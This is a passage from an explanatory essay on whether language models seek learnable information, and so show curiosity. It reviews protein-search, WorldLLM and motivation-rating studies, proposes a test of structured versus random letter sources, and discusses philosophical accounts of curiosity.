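| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 44% | 19% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 14% | 11% | 15% |
| Simple program | 24% | 1% | 1% |

On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different proteins per game. After excluding the 15% of measurements that failed at random, it got about 20 readings of each protein, by which point another reading would have added almost no information.

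The same models also repeated measurements when every reading was exact, so this may not be an attraction to noise. Even then, the three that repeated most spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on proteins they had already tested. These repeats gave no information, and a simple taste for surprise doesn't explain them, because their results were completely predictable.

A shortage of ideas explains more of the repetition. The models had to name new proteins themselves, and the simulation rejected most of their suggestions because only 7% of all proteins worked. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried proteins, all three models repeated themselves less. A running summary of their readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, so the models were not simply forgetting what they had measured.

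Of the other two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved on quickly, and on the artificial set it often chose its winner after measuring it only once. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated measurements more often than the simple program but found a better protein on GB1, although this lead is uncertain. On the artificial set, all five models made a worse final choice than the program.

The task told the models what to look for, and they could average away the noise by repeating measurements. The task thus tests how they gather information for an assigned goal, not whether they abandon a source they can never learn from. The authors' company also publishes the test as a product for training and evaluating agents, so independent replication would be valuable.

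### Predictions from one model, choices from another

Language models can also supply the reward for a separate learner that does the exploring. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for a text game in which players water seeds to grow plants and feed the plants to baby animals. One copy of Phi-3-mini, a small language model from 2024, predicted what would happen after each action. Another copy wrote hypotheses about the game's rules for the first copy's prompt. The learner, a small neural network, chose the actions.

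The researchers compared several rewards for this network. One was the language model's surprise at the outcome. Another was the size of the change in its prediction when it received new hypotheses:

reward = |log *p*(outcome | old hypotheses) − log *p*(outcome | new hypotheses)|

This is a form of learning progress that ignores direction, like the one Ten and colleagues used for the monster game. In another version, the researchers averaged progress within six types of event they had defined by hand.

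Each system's score measures how well it predicted events over the whole of training. A score of 1 means its predictions were perfect throughout, and 0 means they were no better than having no hypotheses.

| What the exploring network received reward for | Growing plants | Growing small animals | Growing large animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
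| Progress on single events | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Surprise worked best, and progress on single events did worse than random actions. The network rewarded for single-event progress spent most of its time just moving onto objects. The hypotheses then dealt only with movement, which probably left little progress to detect elsewhere. In the grid that was half noise, one-step improvement had also done worse than random movement.

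Surprise was unusually well suited to this game. Levy and colleagues describe no source of noise that could have trapped the network. More complicated events also took longer sentences to describe, which made them harder for the language model to predict. Surprise therefore led the network to the events that mattered, but the researchers don't expect this in more complex environments.

Amayuelas and colleagues describe another system, AutoDiscovery, which explores hypotheses about real datasets. A language model rates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment, and a search program receives a reward when the rating changes. The designers of both systems built in the reward, so neither system shows what a language model would choose without one.

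### What models say they want to do

An easier method is to ask models what they would like to do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2024 or early 2025. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to repetitive ones, such as counting to a billion.

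In separate conversations, each model chose one of two tasks and then had to carry it out. The larger the difference between its ratings of the two tasks, the more likely it was to choose the one it rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times the researchers offered a pair, it rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average.

A model's stated motivation therefore helps predict its choices, so it is worth asking about. But Nahum and colleagues did not vary whether a task offered anything to learn. Counting to a billion is repetitive and entirely predictable, but it is also long and pointless, and a model could have learned from human writing that people dislike such work.

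They did test what happens when a model expects its effort to fail. They told each model that one of the two tasks was probably too difficult for it and that trying hard would make no real difference, and the models strongly avoided that task. But the warning was in the prompt, like a label on a box of noise, so the models didn't have to learn from experience that they were making no progress. Offers of money and threats of punishment also changed the models' choices, so the models may have been imitating how people usually react to such statements.

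Other researchers measure curiosity by counting questions. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified 17–28% of the questions in four collections of conversations as oriented towards curiosity. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), a model asked questions in response to 75% of prompts after one method of fine-tuning, 20% after another, and none with prompting alone. These counts don't measure a preference for learnable material, because they don't record whether the answers improved the model's predictions or whether the model stopped asking when they didn't.

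## Would the preference show that a model is curious?

If a model came to prefer structured material to random material as it learned, that would be good evidence that it acts to learn, provided the experimenter could rule out simpler explanations. Whether a model that acts to learn is also curious depends on what curiosity is, which philosophers and psychologists disagree about. On some accounts, a learner can be curious and still fail the test.

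### The argument for the test

The test assumes that curiosity aims at knowing. Whitcomb (2010), in *Curiosity was framed*, says that only knowledge satisfies curiosity, just as only nourishment satisfies hunger. Feeling that one has found an answer isn't enough, in the same way that a pill that made a starving person feel full wouldn't feed them. Whitcomb also admits to checking his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep. He thinks the later checks go wrong in the same way as eating after one has had enough, because he already knows that the clock works.

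If curiosity aims at knowing, a curious learner has no reason to keep exploring a source it has established is random, because random strings follow no rule and there is nothing more to find out. A learner that can tell a source is random, and still finds it as attractive as a structured one, is choosing on some other basis, such as novelty. This is the main reason not to count mere novelty-seeking as curiosity, however much exploration it produces.

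The learner doesn't need a concept of knowledge for this argument to apply. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* points out that a hungry animal may have an urge to eat the thing in front of it without representing nutrients as its goal. Similarly, curiosity can have the function of producing knowledge in a creature that never thinks about what it knows. A language model therefore doesn't have to reflect on its own ignorance to pass the test.

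The comparison with hunger also reveals a weakness in the argument. A hungry person who can't taste the difference between sugar and a calorie-free sweetener will accept either drink, but still needs food. Similarly, a learner could be attracted to novelty because new things usually teach it something, and this would draw it to noise as well. Failing to prefer learnable novelty over noise counts against curiosity only if the learner has had a fair chance to discover that the noise teaches it nothing.

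### Other reasons to choose structure

A positive result needs the same scrutiny, because training may have given the model a preference for meaningful text. Nearly everything people write follows some pattern, and developers train models to give answers that people like. The letter strings have no meaning, but a recurring order may resemble language more than noise does. A preference for meaningful text should persist after the model has learned the order, and it should extend to the mastered source. It is therefore a poor explanation if the model leaves the structured source when its predictions stop improving.

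If a model prefers text that is easy to process, it should find the structured source least attractive at the beginning and more attractive as its predictions improve. A preference for learning progress should produce the opposite pattern, because the model has the most to learn at the beginning. So ease of processing would not explain why a model chose the structured source early and left it late.

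A model might also dislike variability, even in a source it has fully learned. To test this, the experimenter can make the new source noisier than the mastered one. Suppose the next letter in the new cycle has a probability of 0.6, and the other three letters share the rest equally. The entropy rate is then about 1.6 bits per letter, nearly twice the mastered source's 0.85, but the model can still learn 0.4 bits per letter from the new source and nothing from the mastered one. A model that avoids entropy should choose the mastered source throughout, so an early preference for the noisier source would count against this explanation. A source that printed the same letter 21 times would make the contrast sharper.

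Developers also train models to be helpful, so a model may choose the structured source because it expects that a user is more likely to ask about a pattern than about noise. To test this, experimenters could tell the model in some sessions that the user will later need unpredictable strings for passwords. A model guided by usefulness should then choose the random source. If the model still chose the structured source early and left it after learning the cycle, expected usefulness would not explain its choices.

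But acting on expected usefulness may itself be a form of curiosity. Dubey and Griffiths treat curiosity as information-seeking, whether its motive is intrinsic or extrinsic. A model that studied a pattern to prepare for a user's question could count as curious under their definition, but not under the more common one, which requires an intrinsic motive.

Imitation is the hardest explanation to exclude. Human writing treats puzzles as absorbing and static as dull, so a model could prefer puzzles by imitating that writing, without any drive to learn, even if the prompt never mentions curiosity. One check uses the differences between what models and people can learn. An imitating model should stay with a puzzle for about as long as a person would. Imitation would be less plausible if the model left one rule after a single string and another after thirty, in line with its own learning progress.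 Material that the model can learn but that looks like gibberish to people would be especially useful, because an imitating model should leave it quickly.

However, a model could imitate curiosity so well that it tracked its own learning progress and changed its choices accordingly. It would then have all the parts of a learning-progress drive, and imitation would no longer be a rival explanation for the preference. The drive's origin in human writing would matter no more than its origin in evolution does for people.

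A model could also prefer the learnable option at first and leave it later because it favors patterns and tends to move on after a while. The experiment changes the cycle to address this possibility.

### More than a preference

Amayuelas and colleagues require more of a curious agent than the right preference. They derive five criteria from earlier work on curiosity in reinforcement learning, and they propose a behavioural test for each of the first four. This table compares them with the letter experiment:

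| Criterion | Proposed test | Covered by the letter experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts the outcome of an action before taking it, and researchers score the prediction | Yes, through the separate prediction questions |
| Update from interaction | After a set of observations, the agent's errors on new material fall further than those of a control without the observations | Yes, if some copies of the model answer without having read the strings |
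| Act to learn | Among actions of similar value for its task, the agent prefers the more informative one, but not after researchers switch off the signal behind this preference | In part |
| Retain the improvement | The agent stays accurate after losing its context, but not if researchers also erase its lasting memory | No |
| Choose what to investigate | None | No, because the experimenter provides the sources |

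Amayuelas and colleagues call a system that meets the first four a task-driven curious agent. One that also decides for itself what is worth understanding is an open-ended curious agent. In their example, an agent investigates a new material. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each implies for the possible experiments, runs the most informative experiment and revises its hypotheses. If an agent generated just as many hypotheses but tested them in an arbitrary order, they would call its exploration stochastic rather than curious.

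A preference for the structured source is mainly evidence about whether the model acts in order to learn. Even on that question the evidence is incomplete, because the sessions with three random sources change the material but not the model's internal workings.

An ordinary conversation also fails the retention criterion, but it is doubtful that curiosity requires retention. Someone who knew they would forget a detective story by morning could still stay up to find out who did it.

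Amayuelas and colleagues distinguish systems whose parts researchers can inspect from systems in which the relevant computation may be hidden inside a network. They judge the first kind by its design and recommend behavioural tests for the second. They write that until someone has run these tests, curiosity "has not been demonstrated", which doesn't mean that the system isn't curious. Passing the tests would show that the system behaves as the criteria require, but not how it does so.

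This caution is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim that current language-model agents do not explore curiously. An ordinary language model is a system of the hidden kind, so by the paper's rule, someone would have to test it before concluding that it doesn't act to learn.

### Wanting one particular answer

The test assumes that a curious learner wants to predict better, but people are often curious about a single fact. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge. A trivia question opens such a gap and its answer closes it, even if the answer doesn't help with the next question.

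*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) examines this kind of curiosity, which is directed at something the learner can describe but doesn't yet know. In the paper's example, a detective story mentions a splash of dark fluid on a white-papered wall. The reader knows what fluids and walls are, so they can wonder how the splash got there. A waiter then explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall. Once the reader knows this, they have no reason to read the explanation again.

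Ady and colleagues list five properties of specific curiosity. Curiosity directs the learner towards the missing information. It ends when the learner has the answer, and it can end earlier if something distracts the learner. People deliberately seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels. Over time, curiosity builds on what the learner already knows and cares about.

Many of the experiments that Ady and colleagues review use isolated facts. People have spent tokens, opened sealed envelopes or waited to see the answers to trivia questions. When researchers put a trivia question beside an elevator and the answer in the nearby stairwell, more people used the stairs. *The demand for and avoidance of information* also notes that people make real sacrifices for information they can't use, but avoid information about questions they don't like thinking about.

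People can even be curious about a random result. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* used a lottery in which participants saw a vase of 20 red and blue marbles and the amount of money that each colour would win or lose them. They could see how many marbles of each colour there were, so there was no hidden rule to discover. A draw has an entropy of 1 bit when there are ten marbles of each colour, and 0.47 bits when there are 18 of one and two of the other. People were more curious when the outcome was more uncertain. In a similar lottery, *Curiosity or savouring?* found that information-seeking also depended on whether the news was good or bad, so some of the interest may have been in enjoying a win.

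Noise still offers something to know. Nobody can predict a random letter, but a learner can find out what it is by looking at it once it appears. A learner that keeps opening the random source may want to know what each new letter is.

An experimenter could test whether a model wants particular answers by hiding the last letter of each string and letting the model use up one of its choices to see it. A model that regularly chose to see the last letter of random strings would seem to want those answers, and the original test would not detect this.

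One reply is that a random source's answers are too isolated to matter. Ady and colleagues stress that curiosity is selective and favours unknowns related to what the learner already knows, and the next random letter has no such relation. Golman and Loewenstein, in *The desire for knowledge and wisdom*, treat the wish for a specific piece of information as part of a more general desire to make sense of the world. The marbles are not a clear counterexample, because participants had money at stake. The letters have no consequences for the model, so if it kept seeking them, that would be harder to understand as curiosity.

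Specific curiosity could also lead a learner to pass the test. A model that noticed signs of a pattern in the structured strings could want to know what it was, and so choose that source. It would have no similar question about the mastered source. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) describes an experiment with trivia questions in which people were most curious when they had a good guess but weren't sure. A model that half knew the cycle would be in a similar position.

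But the two kinds of curiosity should end differently. Ady and colleagues treat each instance of specific curiosity as either on or off. A model that only wanted to know the order of the letters should stop once it was sure, even if more strings would help it estimate how often the cycle breaks. A model that followed its learning progress should lose interest more gradually. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* uses gradual loss of interest as an argument against tying curiosity to a question. Someone either has the answer to a simple question or doesn't, but young rats in a new maze explore less and less as they learn its layout.

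### Curiosity about randomness and novelty

A learner may also be curious about whether a source is random, and how long it needs to find out depends on which alternatives it considers. Suppose it considers only the six possible cycles of four letters, each with a probability of 0.85 for the next letter in the cycle. If the source is in fact random, each letter after the first provides, on average, this much evidence against any one of the cycles:

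evidence = ¼ log₂ (0.25 / 0.85) + ¾ log₂ (0.25 / 0.05) = 1.30 bits

A string of 21 letters therefore provides about 26 bits of evidence, or odds of about 67 million to one. One string is normally enough to rule out all six cycles. But a learner that also considers rules spanning many letters, or the output of a strong cipher, can never rule out every alternative, so it could stay with the random source for a long time and look just like a learner that seeks novelty.

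The learning-progress theory is consistent with interest in a random source, provided the interest fades as the learner excludes the more plausible rules the source might follow. In some extra sessions, the experimenter could tell the model which source is random. If the model had been choosing that source only to find out whether it was random, it should then stop choosing it.

Novelty-seeking in people is a more serious challenge. In the experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, adults kept exploring randomly connected images, and a novelty-seeking model described their choices best. Nautilus also describes a "novelty bonus" in games where options pay out with different probabilities. People often give up a likely reward to try a new option. If we call these people curious, it seems unfair not to call a language model curious when it behaves the same way.

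But in such games the new option has an unknown chance of paying out, and players learn the odds by trying it. Seeking novelty here can be a sensible way to learn, so it doesn't show that people are curious about things that teach them nothing.

Berlyne distinguished specific exploration, which aims to find out something in particular, from diversive exploration, which relieves boredom or provides stimulation. Ady and colleagues report that diversive exploration seemed to him to have motives "quite different from curiosity". Others speak of "diversive curiosity", so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "curiosity".

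Ady and colleagues describe curiosity as an umbrella term for several kinds of information-seeking, which may have different mechanisms. On this view, following one's learning progress is one kind of curiosity and wanting a particular answer is another. If a model showed no preference for structured material, the most reasonable interpretation seems to be that it showed no sign of the first kind but might still have the second.

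Calling every kind of novelty-seeking "curiosity" would make the term much less useful. An agent stuck in front of a noisy television would then count as curious, even though it would behave the same way if it could not learn anything.

### Acting to learn and feeling interested

The claim that a system acts to learn is about how it works, namely that its choices depend on what it could learn and would change if there were less to learn. An experimenter can test this by changing the material. These experiments don't address the separate question of whether the system feels interested.

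Loewenstein thinks curiosity involves deprivation, so a system that acted to learn without feeling any lack might be missing part of what he means by the word. However, Ady and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much evidence there is that curiosity is unpleasant. They also built a simple agent with three of their five properties, which moved around a grid where one place made it curious and sent it looking for a target. They wrote the rule for when the agent recognised something as unknown. They also gave it a computational counterpart of discomfort, but found that it still behaved in a recognisably curious way without this part. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the agent's curious behaviour whether it had even this simple stand-in for discomfort.

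*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* suggests that feelings may be a poor guide to curiosity in people too. It treats curiosity as an emotional state, in a broad sense, that makes investigation attractive and learning rewarding. But it denies that feelings about one's own ignorance are the basic driver of curious behaviour, although they may help explain what people say about their curiosity.

A language model that calls the structured source fascinating may only be repeating what people write about puzzles. If its choices also followed its learning progress, that would support the claim that it acts to learn, but it could make the same choices whether or not it felt interested.
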